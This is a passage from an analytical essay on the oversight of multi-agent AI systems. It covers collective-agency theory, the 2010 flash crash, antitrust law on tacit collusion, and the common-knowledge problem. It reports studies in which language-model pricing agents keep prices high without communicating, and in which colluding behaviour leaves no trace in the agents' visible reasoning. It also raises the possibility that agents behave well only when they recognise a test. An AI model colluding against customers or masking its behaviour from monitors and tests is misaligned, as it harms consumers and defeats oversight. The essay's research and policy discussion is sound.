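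Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails at random, and V is whether their choices match. If V always stays the same in the next round, the current V gives one bit of information about the next V, but neither agent's choice alone gives any, so S = 1. If instead the agents always make the same choice, V is that choice, and it repeats every round, then the group's state and each agent's state all carry the same bit, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Agents that move in perfect formation can therefore get a negative score, so an overseer who used S to look for coordinated swarms could miss them.

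Because small samples can produce positive scores by chance, Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which leaves the round's total unchanged but destroys any stable roles. The other rearranges short blocks of the record in time, which keeps the agents' identities but breaks up longer patterns of adjustment between them.

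He also measured pairwise synergy, which is the information about two agents' joint next move that only the pair together provides. In addition, he measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error. A small p-value means the result would be unlikely if there were no effect.

| | Rules only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Macro-synergy above shuffled records** | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
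| **Groups with significant pairwise synergy** | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| **Three agents predict the group's next error** | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that thinking about others turns a collection of individuals into an integrated, goal-directed group. The last row supports him, and the agents in those groups also differed from one another more consistently. But the same groups have the weakest synergy. Three of their members predicted the group's error no better than the best-informed two, so the instruction seems to have aligned the agents more than it made them depend on one another in complex ways. Their complementary behavior was also hardly spontaneous, because they had been instructed to complement the group.

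The groups that thought about others were not significantly more successful, either. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the overlap in what the agents' guesses reveal) predicted success alone, but the combination did (p = 0.014).

Some results also depend on how one processes the data. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that guess midpoints, only the groups that thought about others showed pairwise synergy (p = 0.025). When he kept the three categories but used a simpler correction for trends over time, those groups showed none (p = 0.991). He considers the comparison with simulated agents the better test because it removes patterns that need no coordination.

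Only about 3.5% of individual groups had significant macro-synergy at the 5% level, which is no more than one would expect by chance. The evidence for macro-synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so it is little help to an overseer, who usually has to judge whether one particular swarm is a collective.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, solved the game in at most 14% of groups and mostly swung between too high and too low. The others succeeded in 51% to 75% of groups. Agents running on Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, without considering that the others' guesses could have changed. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Riedl emphasises that he used only one simple task and that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought, since it also arises in much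 simpler systems.

Synergy isn't evidence of a goal either, because the formula would work just as well if V were the total number of words the agents wrote. Synergy can show that a group has structure its members lack individually, but someone who holds the fourth view must still show that the structure serves a goal.

### Predictable without cooperating

The eight traders have something like an end, in that they behave as if they were trying to maximise their combined gains. The one-agent model correctly predicts how they react to a fee, yet each trader cares only about its own credits. Besides markets of buyers and sellers, Jørgensen and colleagues mention pollinating insects and flowering plants as groups we might treat as agents. The bee collects food and the plant reproduces, but neither aims to pollinate the meadow. Bratman would not call either case joint action, and the behavioural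 definition does not rule out in advance that even opponents could form a collective agent.

One response is to accept this. The platform's owner wants to know what a fee will do, and the one-agent model predicts this correctly whether or not the traders cooperate. But the owner might then place every busy market under group-level oversight, which includes the power to halt all its members at once, just because the market is easy to predict.

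A better response is to test the group with a wider range of changes. Suppose the platform offers a faster network for 8 credits, and the network is worth 2 credits to each of the eight traders. A single agent seeking the largest combined gain would buy it, since the total benefit of 16 credits exceeds the price. No trader would pay 8 credits for a benefit of 2, so nobody buys it unless they arrange to share the cost. In that case, the one-agent model that predicted the effects of fees makes the wrong prediction. A and B, the two translators, would probably look for a way to split the bill if the network helped them finish the manual.

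Whether a set counts as one agent therefore depends on which changes the investigator considers. Jørgensen and colleagues let the restrictions on translation between models depend on context. This is sensible for a mathematical framework, but an overseer has to choose the restrictions. For oversight, the most useful changes to consider are those that members with a common aim would handle differently from members that only respond to one another.

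Moen raises the opposite worry, that even well-organised groups may be hard to predict as agents. Members may misreport their views on minor questions to get their way on major ones, as B could in the claims office by voting that a policy had lapsed. The office may then record something that most of its members know is false. Someone who treated the office as a rational agent with access to the policy documents would expect it to get this right, but the error would not surprise someone who knew what B wanted.

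Moen compares this to spilling water on a keyboard. When a key stops working, knowing what a computer is for no longer helps, and one has to look at the parts. He concludes that treating groups as agents is reliable only under ideal circumstances, though he allows that it may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do.

His argument is a problem for List and Pettit, who rely on such procedures to show that groups have minds of their own. It is less of a problem for the fourth view, which does not imply that any particular group is a collective agent. To the extent that members vote strategically and the one-agent model predicts badly, the group is not one. The problem can sometimes be avoided, as with the VCG rule, whose payments remove the incentive to lie.

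The word "best" is still a problem, because someone with complete information about every member could usually predict the group from its members, so a one-agent model might never be the best one available. Jørgensen and colleagues give practical reasons to use it anyway. The members may be a black box, working out how they will settle may take too much computing, and some questions are about the group itself, such as how country A would react to a policy of country B. These reasons vary with the observer. A regulator who sees only a swarm's total traffic may have to treat it as one agent, while a developer with full logs may not. It would be strange if the swarm were an agent for one of them and not for the other. The definition of abstraction avoids this because it requires only that the two models agree, which they can do whether or not anyone needs the simpler one.

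### Does a group have to be able to make a promise?

Pettit doubts that observed behaviour is enough in practice. In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), he argues that what justifies us in regarding a group as an agent is evidence that it engages with others as a person would. The group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments. He thinks they are more than fronts for their members, because members who want a group to be as rational as an agent must be have to give it an identity and integrity of its own.

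This is attractive for human organisations. Suppose a company closes a factory and raises its prices. It may be seeking profit or preparing for a sale, or two directors may have struck a bargain that nobody else likes. An outsider sees only a few actions and cannot rerun the year with different prices. But if the company signs a contract, explains a delay when a customer complains, and keeps to the terms after they become expensive, the outsider has much better evidence that a single point of view lies behind its actions. Pettit's later *Five elements of group agency* lists an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice among the things a group agent needs, along with members who follow its guidance.

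A behaviourist can reply that making and keeping a promise is also behaviour. "It will deliver on Friday because it said so" is a prediction, so a company that keeps its word passes both the fourth view's test and Pettit's. This is correct but doesn't fully answer Pettit, whose point is that without promises made and kept, we would seldom have enough evidence to tell whether a group is an agent.

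The stronger reply is that software makes this obstacle much smaller. Nobody can run a company 600 times, but Riedl ran 600 groups of agents, and a developer could do the same with a swarm while changing its instructions, resources or incentives. Promises are also weaker evidence when the members are language models, because one agent can easily write "we undertake to stop at noon" on behalf of a hundred others that never read the message. And a swarm that formed without anyone's permission may have no spokesperson and no reason to deal with outsiders, so an overseer could wait a long time for it to make a commitment.

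Pettit's argument still applies after an incident, when investigators have one set of logs and may be unable to recreate the conditions. A single run is usually consistent with several goals, so it would help to know whether the agents ever took responsibility for one another, for instance whether a commitment made by one agent changed what the others did. If the developer can still run the same agents, it could ask one of them to commit the group to stopping at noon and see how many of the others stop.

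## Fifth view: oversee harmful interaction, whether or not there is a collective agent

The fifth view holds that the right reason to oversee agents together is harm arising from the way they affect one another, even if they don't form a collective agent or act jointly. If a swarm of agents is jamming a payment network, for example, an overseer has to deal with the whole swarm, whether or not its members would keep a promise that one of them made for the group.

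On this view, the test cases that least resemble a collective agent are the more worrying ones. The four agents that move a company's records are the best candidate for a collective, but they do no harm, so nobody has to treat them as a unit. The two agents fighting over a server share no aim, but if the server holds hospital records, someone should be watching both agents and able to halt them. The forty trading agents that all sell at 10:02 may wreck a market without knowing that the others exist.

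### A crash that nobody planned

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company left the sale to a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to a joint report published that September by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

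High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The futures stopped falling after the exchange's computers paused trading in them for five seconds, and share prices recovered much of their loss within about twenty minutes.

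The fund's rule makes sense in ordinary conditions, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. It failed because much of the trading was a response to the sales. Testing the program alone would have shown that it did what its owner wanted.

A British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to charges that included placing large orders he meant to cancel, and people still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash. But the high-frequency traders had no plan with him or with the fund, and it is hard to name a goal that all of them were pursuing together.

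### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents such as competing sellers cooperate when nobody outside the group wants them to.

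They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One is "emergent agency", meaning goals or capabilities that appear only when harmless systems combine. The others include private information, feedback loops and the structure of the network that connects the agents. An overseer who waited for signs of a collective agent would therefore be watching for only part of what can go wrong.

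*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment that shows mild miscoordination. AI workers had to solve a puzzle with twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards. No worker had enough clues to solve it alone, so the workers copied their clues into a shared table, and a final model used the table to choose an answer. With three workers holding two cards each, the group was right 26% of the time. With four workers holding four cards each and no duplicates, it was always right. A group of small models that pooled all its clues this way scored 58 percentage points higher than a model almost nine times as large that made the same number of calls without the table. Replacing a worker with a more capable one does not help if the decisive clue never reaches the table.

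The two carts stuck in a warehouse aisle count as conflict in this scheme because each agent's only goal is to get its own cart through, though neither aims to harm the other. The forty sellers don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because they neither try to cooperate nor fail to. Their case fits among the network effects that Hammond and colleagues describe, which include correlated failures. "Harmful interaction" is therefore a slightly narrow name for what the fifth view covers, unless it includes agents that affect one another only through a market price.

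Collusion is the difficult case. Two sellers may charge the same high price because they agreed to, or because each watches the other's price and sets its own accordingly. The customer pays the same either way, but in most legal systems only the agreement is an offence.

### How competition law separates agreement from anticipation

The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a court has to find some kind of agreement. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner knows that if she cuts her price, the other will soon match it and both will earn less, so neither does. If each owner worked this out alone, they have not broken the Act, even though drivers pay more than they would if the stations competed hard.

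The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954). The owner of a cinema in a Baltimore suburb wanted to show new films at the same time as the cinemas downtown, and every major distributor refused. Each distributor had its own business reason to prefer downtown cinemas, and a jury found in their favor. The Court upheld the verdict, holding that a jury could treat the distributors' similar conduct as evidence of an agreement, but that the conduct was not itself an agreement.

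In *Twombly* (2007), the Court applied the distinction at the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers claimed that the large regional companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint described parallel behaviour and asserted an agreement behind it. The Court held that this was not enough, because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its territory. Plaintiffs must state facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand the defendants' internal documents. This requirement is a serious obstacle in a case about AI agents, because the defendants usually hold the logs that might reveal an agreement.

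The legal scholar Donald Turner defended the rule in 1962. He argued that a seller cannot help knowing what its rivals charge, and that a court could hardly order it to set prices as though it didn't know. Richard Posner replied a few years later that firms which keep prices high by mutual understanding have in substance agreed to do so, whether or not they spoke. The courts have largely followed Turner. His argument is weaker for software, because a firm can easily hide rivals' prices from its pricing agent.

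*Interstate Circuit* (1939) shows what can count as evidence of agreement. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they make later-run cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket to certain films and stop showing those films in double bills. Every copy of the letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that its rivals had received the same demand. A distributor that imposed the terms alone would have risked losing business, but imposing them would be profitable if everyone did it. The distributors then changed their practices similarly, and they did not call as witnesses the managers who could have explained why. The Court allowed the inference of agreement, though nobody produced a reply from one distributor to another. It was enough that the distributors knew they were being invited to act together and accepted by taking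 part.

Lawyers now call such evidence *plus factors*. They include conduct that would be against a firm's interest if it acted alone, a sudden break with past practice, and contact between rivals. Overseers can look for these among software agents too, but they need to know what an agent is trying to achieve to judge whether its conduct is against its interest.

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and the Court of Justice applied this rule to a computer platform in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. In August 2009, its administrator messaged them through the system about limiting discounts on online bookings to 3%, and the system then applied the cap. An agency could still offer a larger discount, but had to take extra technical steps.

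The Court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that any agency had read it. Together with other objective evidence, it could support a presumption that an agency knew of the message, but the agency could rebut this by showing, for instance, that it had never opened that part of the system. If an agency did know, a court could presume it had taken part unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities, or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. An agency could therefore be liable for doing nothing, but only if it knew of the message.

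It may be easier to establish who received what when the sellers use AI agents. A log can show whether a seller's agent processed the message before it set a price. The log would not show that the seller's human staff knew about the message, and a court might still have to decide whether the firm counts as knowing what its agent received.

### High prices without a message

A numerical example illustrates the petrol stations' reasoning. Economists who study pricing programs often use a market in which two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If both charge 1.473, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round), each earns 22.30 per period. If both charge 1.925, the price a monopolist selling both products would set, each earns 33.75.

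Suppose both firms are charging 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.65. It earns 41.15 in that period, and the other's profit drops to 19.49. If the other responds by dropping to the competitive price and the first has to follow, each earns 22.30 per period until the price war ends. Compared with keeping its price at 1.925, the first firm gains 7.40 once and loses 11.45 in every period of the price war. A firm that expects retaliation and cares about later profits will therefore leave its price unchanged, even without a promise from its rival or a shared goal.

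Researchers often measure how far a market has moved from competition to monopoly by the *profit gain*,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit at the competitive price, and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let programs compete in a market of this kind. Each program used Q-learning, keeping an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible price and revising it by trial and error. The programs had access to the previous period's prices but could not communicate. The profit gain was typically between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. However, the programs needed very long training,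 during which a real firm would have lost money.

Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the same market. Each agent saw its own cost, sales and profit and both agents' prices for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for its next turn. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions did not mention collusion or that its rival was also software.

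The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two prompts. The first prompt included a warning not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were markedly higher with the first, and total profits there were close to a monopolist's. According to the August 2026 revision, the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

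To find out why, the researchers went back to an early period in each run and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. Avoiding retaliation therefore seems to be part of the explanation, as in the example of the price cut from 1.925.

The effect extends beyond prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to produce ended up dividing the market between them.

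An obvious remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tried this with a small reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, in 20 runs of each variant:

| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximise profit** | 1.669 | 0.442 |
| **Maximise profit and avoid collusion** | 1.900 | 0.188 |
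| **The same, with a definition of "cartel"** | 2.068 | 0.013 |

The instruction raised prices and lowered profits, so both customers and sellers were worse off. The agents seem to have priced less sensibly rather than more competitively, though the results varied a lot between runs. A larger model, GPT-5.4, responded better to such instructions.

Reading the agents' reasoning did not help much either. The researchers altered the small model's internal activity as it wrote, which moved the profit gain from 0.013 to 0.781. Across that range, another model that read the reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34%, and a panel of seven judges did no better. Fish and colleagues showed that changing an agent's written plan can change its prices. These results show that prices can also change a great deal without any visible sign in the text.

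*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller takes all the customers. Theory predicts prices close to cost in this market, and most standard learning programs reached them. Language-model agents did so only under some arrangements. When each agent set a price every period and saw the full history of its rival's prices, consumers kept 15% of the total benefit from trade. When each agent saw only a summary of its own results and revised its pricing every 25 or 50 periods, consumers kept 95%.

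The researchers also changed one feature at a time in the gentler market that Fish and colleagues used. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between the actual and competitive prices, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. The form in which an agent gave its price made little difference.

One of their results is hard to explain by even a tacit understanding between the programs. A standard program called UCB keeps an optimistic estimate of its own profit at each price and picks the price with the highest estimate, without using the rival's price. When two UCB programs competed, the price after ten million periods was still 93% of the way from cost to the maximum. Neither program anticipated the other in any sense, let alone shared an intention with it.

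But agents do not always reach high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that the measured effect of collusion fell from 36% with three patient language-model agents to 3% with five, and that agents paired with Q-learning programs stayed near competitive prices for 1,000 periods. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, however, four agents settled on the maximum price from period 74 onwards. A single run is weak evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that adding sellers always keeps prices down.

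### Statutes on shared pricing software

Legislators have so far concentrated on software that several firms share. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a law firm's survey of the new state laws, describes the broadest of them, California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends, but does not define coercion.

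AB 325 also addresses the problem that *Twombly* creates for plaintiffs. A complaint under the state's main antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. This change may matter more than the ban. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) points out that a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not prohibit much that was previously legal.

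Other states have focused on rented housing. Since January 2026, Connecticut has prohibited software that processes competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or on leaving homes empty. Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut Passes State Antitrust Statute* (2026) calls it the first state law to limit its ban explicitly to nonpublic data. New Jersey passed an act in July 2026 that takes effect a year later. Its wording comes closest to the fifth view, since it prohibits specified forms of "parallel pricing coordination" in rents. Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted* (2026) describes a federal bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar that would have courts presume an agreement when companies share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. The Senate had not passed the bill when Skadden wrote.

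Most of this would not apply to the experiments. In the market Fish and colleagues studied, each firm has its own agent, and the agents use only public prices as information about their rivals, so Connecticut's rule would not apply even if the agents were setting rents. According to Paul, Weiss, California's rule does not cover firms that develop or use their own pricing tools. It is less clear what happens when two firms build separate agents on the same commercial language model. A plaintiff could argue that the model is the common algorithm, but would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

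### What to measure, and who would answer for it

A regime based on effects would need a measure of harm, and profit gain alone can mislead. The agents with a definition of "cartel" in their prompt had almost no profit gain, so they would have passed a test of profits, yet they charged customers more than a monopolist would. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* therefore proposes that an agent must also price rationally and near the competitive level.

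Average prices are a better guide to what customers lose, but they give little indication of the cause. The same average can result from a steady high price or from a cycle in which one agent keeps the price up and another repeatedly undercuts it. Bichler and colleagues therefore want regulators to have the price of every transaction over time.

In a real market, nobody knows exactly what the competitive price would be, because it depends on how customers would respond to prices that no one has charged. This is one reason to test agents in simulated markets, where the researcher sets the demand and can calculate the competitive price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that firms use such tests to get an agent certified before it may set prices. The tests would stay off the public internet, and the agent would face copies of itself as well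 as rivals known to be competitive or collusive. The certificate would lapse if the firm changed the agent's prompt.

Bichler and colleagues would also vary what the agent sees, how much it remembers and how often it acts, because a model that is harmless in one arrangement can cost customers money in another. They would require firms to log the model version, the prompt, the information the agent received, the price it recommended and any changes made by people.

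An agent might price competitively only because it recognises that it is being tested. The certification proposal compares this to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but not on the road. It suggests looking for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity. This method is unfinished research, so certified agents would still need monitoring once in use.

The same proposal makes the firm that uses the agent responsible. Neither prompts nor reasoning reliably reveal an intention, so the firm would have to show from the agent's behaviour that the agent does not undermine competition. US enforcers already seem unwilling to accept ignorance as an excuse. Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice said "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

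Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, divide the responsibility differently. They studied AI agents at work in a computational biology laboratory and found that the people in charge often could not tell what an agent had done or when to step in. A pause button is of little use to these people, who may still be blamed if something goes wrong. Passi and Singh want builders to make agents' work easy to inspect and steer. They want the organisations that deploy agents to obtain rights to audit the records, arrange independent reviews of incidents, and give supervisors enough time and authority to act.

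Such a division works well enough when one organisation deploys all the agents. In a market, each firm might have perfect records of its own agent and still lack the records from the other side of the interaction that would explain the outcome. Only a platform, an exchange or a regulator could combine both sides' records. Han's simulation gives another reason to care about records. Its agents could file false reports for private gain, and penalties were useful only if an audit could identify the false reports.

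### Too late, too broad, and nobody to stop

An oversight regime that waits for harm may act too late to prevent much of it. The flash crash of 2010 was largely over before anyone could have met to discuss it. High prices do their harm more slowly, and a court can award damages for them, but halting agents after they have leaked medical records doesn't undo the leak.

This view may also cover ordinary market behaviour. Prices rise together when a harvest fails, and share prices fall together when a war breaks out. The certification proposal makes this objection to enforcement based on effects alone, because many markets have high prices or stable market shares for reasons unrelated to coordination. An authority relying only on effects would either leave real collusion alone or penalise lawful conduct.

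Part of the answer is that oversight, unlike punishment, can begin without proof of wrongdoing. A regulator can investigate unusual prices and find that a failed harvest caused them. Competition authorities already conduct market inquiries on this basis. But halting forty honest sellers during a real shortage would itself do harm.

The third objection is that a harmful interaction may have no culprit. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent charged the maximum price in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival matched that price two-thirds of the time and slightly undercut it in the other periods, taking every customer. An overseer could blame the first agent for keeping the price up or the second for earning 66% of the profit. Removing the first might lower prices, or its replacement might also learn to charge the maximum.

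Supporters can reply that stopping an interaction doesn't require blaming anyone. The pause in May 2010 applied to everyone trading the futures, and the exchange did not have to decide whose program was at fault. A month later, the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In a market with pricing agents, the platform could delay or hide rivals' prices. Such measures also need testing. In the run just described, the second agent could see its rival's prices. In another run it could not, and the average market price was 0.26 instead of 0.356, on a scale with a maximum of 0.36. The lower price was still far above the competitive level.

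To act before harm occurs, an overseer could set thresholds on features of the system that are known in advance:

- *Connectivity:* how many agents can exchange messages, write to the same memory or respond to the same signal.
- *Scale:* how many agents run at once, and how much computing time they can use.
- *Access:* whether the agents can spend money, change credentials, run code on other machines or control equipment.

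A set of agents that crossed a threshold would come under some form of group-level oversight. This approach doesn't require a theory of group minds. Ten agents that can all contact one another have 45 possible channels between them, and a thousand have 499,500, so it is reasonable to require more of someone who connects a thousand.

But the thresholds have to depend on the harm. Two pricing agents with no private channel would fall below almost any limit on connectivity or scale, but they can still keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, collusion was weaker with five agents than with two, so a threshold on the number of agents would direct attention to the safer market. Access can matter more than connectivity or scale. Four agents that control a city's water supply deserve closer attention than a thousand that only summarise articles. A developer could also evade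 any fixed number by running one agent fewer or dividing a swarm between two accounts.

An overseer can thus use thresholds to decide when to look and pauses to interrupt the agents, without first finding that they form a group. Thresholds and pauses are less help in choosing a remedy afterwards, so the overseer still has a practical reason to ask whether the agents share a goal. Closing the channel between two agents may be enough if they only react to each other, but agents pursuing a goal together may look for another channel, and the overseer may have to halt them both.

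## Must the members know that they are a group?

Bratman, Gilbert, List and Pettit, and Tuomela and Miller disagree about much, but they all include common knowledge, or something close to it, in their accounts of acting together. Taken literally, this condition requires each agent to know who is taking part and what each intends, to know that the others know this, and so on without end. Agents that communicate by sending messages can hardly ever reach this state. So either such agents hardly ever act jointly, which is hard to believe of the two translators, or joint action requires less than full common knowledge.

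### Why anyone would ask for so much

Suppose two agents, C and D, have to move an online shop to a new server at midnight. C controls the website and D controls the payment system. If only one of them switches, customers pay for orders that the shop never receives. C will therefore switch only if it believes that D will, and D is in the same position. As in Hi-Lo, each agent's belief about the other depends on what it thinks the other believes, so each belief seems to need a further belief to support it. This reasoning led researchers on teamwork to treat common belief as necessary for joint behavior for more than 25 years, as Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) explain in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*.

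A second argument compares a public announcement with a whisper, using a case by the philosopher Daniel Greco that appears in Harvey Lederman's survey *Common Knowledge* (2017). Each student in a class must write down the name of a US state. Each wins $10 if they all write the same name and it isn't the state they are in. If the professor mentions to the whole class that she grew up in Maine, the students have an obvious choice. If she instead whispers this to each student and says she is telling nobody else, they all know it, but none of them can expect the others to write "Maine". She could also whisper to each student that she is telling everyone, but that only this student knows she is. That adds a level of knowledge but still doesn't give the students an obvious choice, and she could keep adding levels in this way indefinitely.

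Lederman doubts that the series proves much. In experiments he cites, people performed close to chance at remembering statements with six nested attitudes. The later whispers may fail because the students can't follow them, or can't trust their classmates to follow them, rather than because a higher level is missing.

Gilbert's view provides a third argument. If Jack and Sue had each expressed readiness to walk together, but neither could tell whether the other had heard, Sue would not know whether she was entitled to rebuke Jack for drawing ahead. If neither party can end a commitment alone, both should at least be able to recognise it.

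### The two generals

The *coordinated attack* problem, which Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, is the standard demonstration that common knowledge is hard to get. Two divisions of an army occupy two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

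The northern general sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. But he does not know that it has arrived, so he won't attack yet. The southern general sends back a confirmation, which also arrives, but she does not know that it has, and she knows that he won't attack without it. He can confirm the confirmation, but then he does not know whether his new message has arrived.

If a plan never lets one general attack alone, the generals will never attack, however many messages they exchange. Suppose such a plan did lead to an attack, and let n be the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. Then n is at least one, because without a message the southern general has never heard of the attack. The sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it were lost. The other general would then have to attack too, since the plan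 never lets one attack alone. The generals would therefore attack after only n − 1 delivered messages, which contradicts the assumption that n was the smallest number.

Halpern and Moses prove that the generals would need common knowledge of the attack, and that each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. Suppose C sends D the plan for midnight, they confirm each other's messages in turn, and every message has a 10% chance of getting lost. As the messages arrive, the agents gain the following knowledge:

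1. D knows the plan.
2. C knows that D knows it.
3. D knows that C knows that D knows it.
4. C knows that D knows that C knows that D knows it.

All four messages arrive about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and when they do, C and D have four levels of mutual knowledge. Ten messages in a row all arrive 35% of the time. If the agents sent each message three times, all three copies would be lost only once in a thousand cases. Four messages in a row would then get through more than 99% of the time, but C and D would still have four levels of mutual knowledge, not infinitely many.

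### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in 1989 in which having four levels instead of an infinite number makes a practical difference. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, works through the game with a loss rate of 10%, and his numbers also fit a version of the shop.

There is an even chance that the new server is ready, and only C can see whether it is. An agent that doesn't switch gets 0. If the server is ready and both switch, each gets 1. An agent that switches alone, or to a server that isn't ready, loses 2. When the server is ready, C's machine automatically sends a message to D's machine, and the two machines keep replying to each other until a message gets lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own machine has sent.

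If D's machine has sent no messages, either the server isn't ready (probability 10/11) or C's first message got lost (probability 1/11). D can expect at best 1/11 − 20/11 = −19/11 from switching, so it stays on the old server. If C's machine has sent exactly one message, the server is ready but no reply has come. Either the message got lost (probability 10/19) or the reply did (probability 9/19). If the message got lost, D has sent nothing and will stay. So even if D would switch after sending a reply, C can expect only 9/19 − 20/19 = −11/19 from switching, and it stays too. The same reasoning applies to D after it has sent one message, and then to every higher count, so rational agents never switch, even after fifty messages.

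It helps to see which numbers matter. If q is the chance that the other agent switches, switching pays only when

q − 2(1 − q) > 0, that is, when q > 2/3.

But an agent whose exchange has stopped always thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message got lost, and that the other agent's count is therefore too low for it to switch. Even if only one message in a million is lost, the probability is still just over a half. If the penalty for a failed switch were ½ instead of 2, however, switching would be the better choice whenever q was above 1/3, and both agents could reasonably switch once D had received the first message.

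### Boards that agents read at different times

Many groups of agents share a board, a file where each can post notes for the others. A board prevents lost messages but doesn't solve the problem, as another example from Halpern and Moses shows. Suppose an entry reaches D either immediately or exactly one minute after C posts it, and both agents know this. At 12:00, C posts "server ready" without noting the time.

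C can be sure at 12:01 that D has read the entry. But D can't tell whether the entry it read was new or a minute old, so D has to wait another minute to be sure that C is sure. D may have read the entry as late as 12:01, so C can't count on this before 12:02. Every further round of "C knows that D knows" takes another minute. By one o'clock they have completed sixty rounds, and they will never complete them all.

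Uncertainty about timing causes this, not delay alone. If every entry took exactly one minute, it would be common knowledge at 12:01 that C had posted this one. The same would be true if C had written the time on the entry and both agents shared a perfect clock. Halpern and Moses argue that timing in practical systems is always somewhat imprecise, and prove that no new fact can become common knowledge in such a system. The result applies to people too, since the members of an audience don't all take in a sentence at the same instant.

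Processors whose knowledge consists of what is in a common memory are an exception. If one of them knows something, it is common knowledge among them all. Language-model agents seldom fit this description, because each works from text that other software copied into its input earlier, and the shared board may have changed since.

These results create a problem for the joint persistent goal of Levesque, Cohen and Nunes. When B learned that the customer no longer wanted the manual, it had to make this a common belief between itself and A. If messages could get lost and B believed only what its evidence established, it would never finish, so a programmer has to let B stop after one or two confirmations.

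Halpern and Moses propose weaker conditions for such cases. In one, everyone comes to know the fact within a short interval, everyone comes to know within such an interval that this is so, and so on. A broadcast that reaches all the agents within two seconds of one another can produce this state, which is enough if they need to act within the same margin. A shop could probably tolerate a two-second gap at midnight.

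### High probability instead of knowledge

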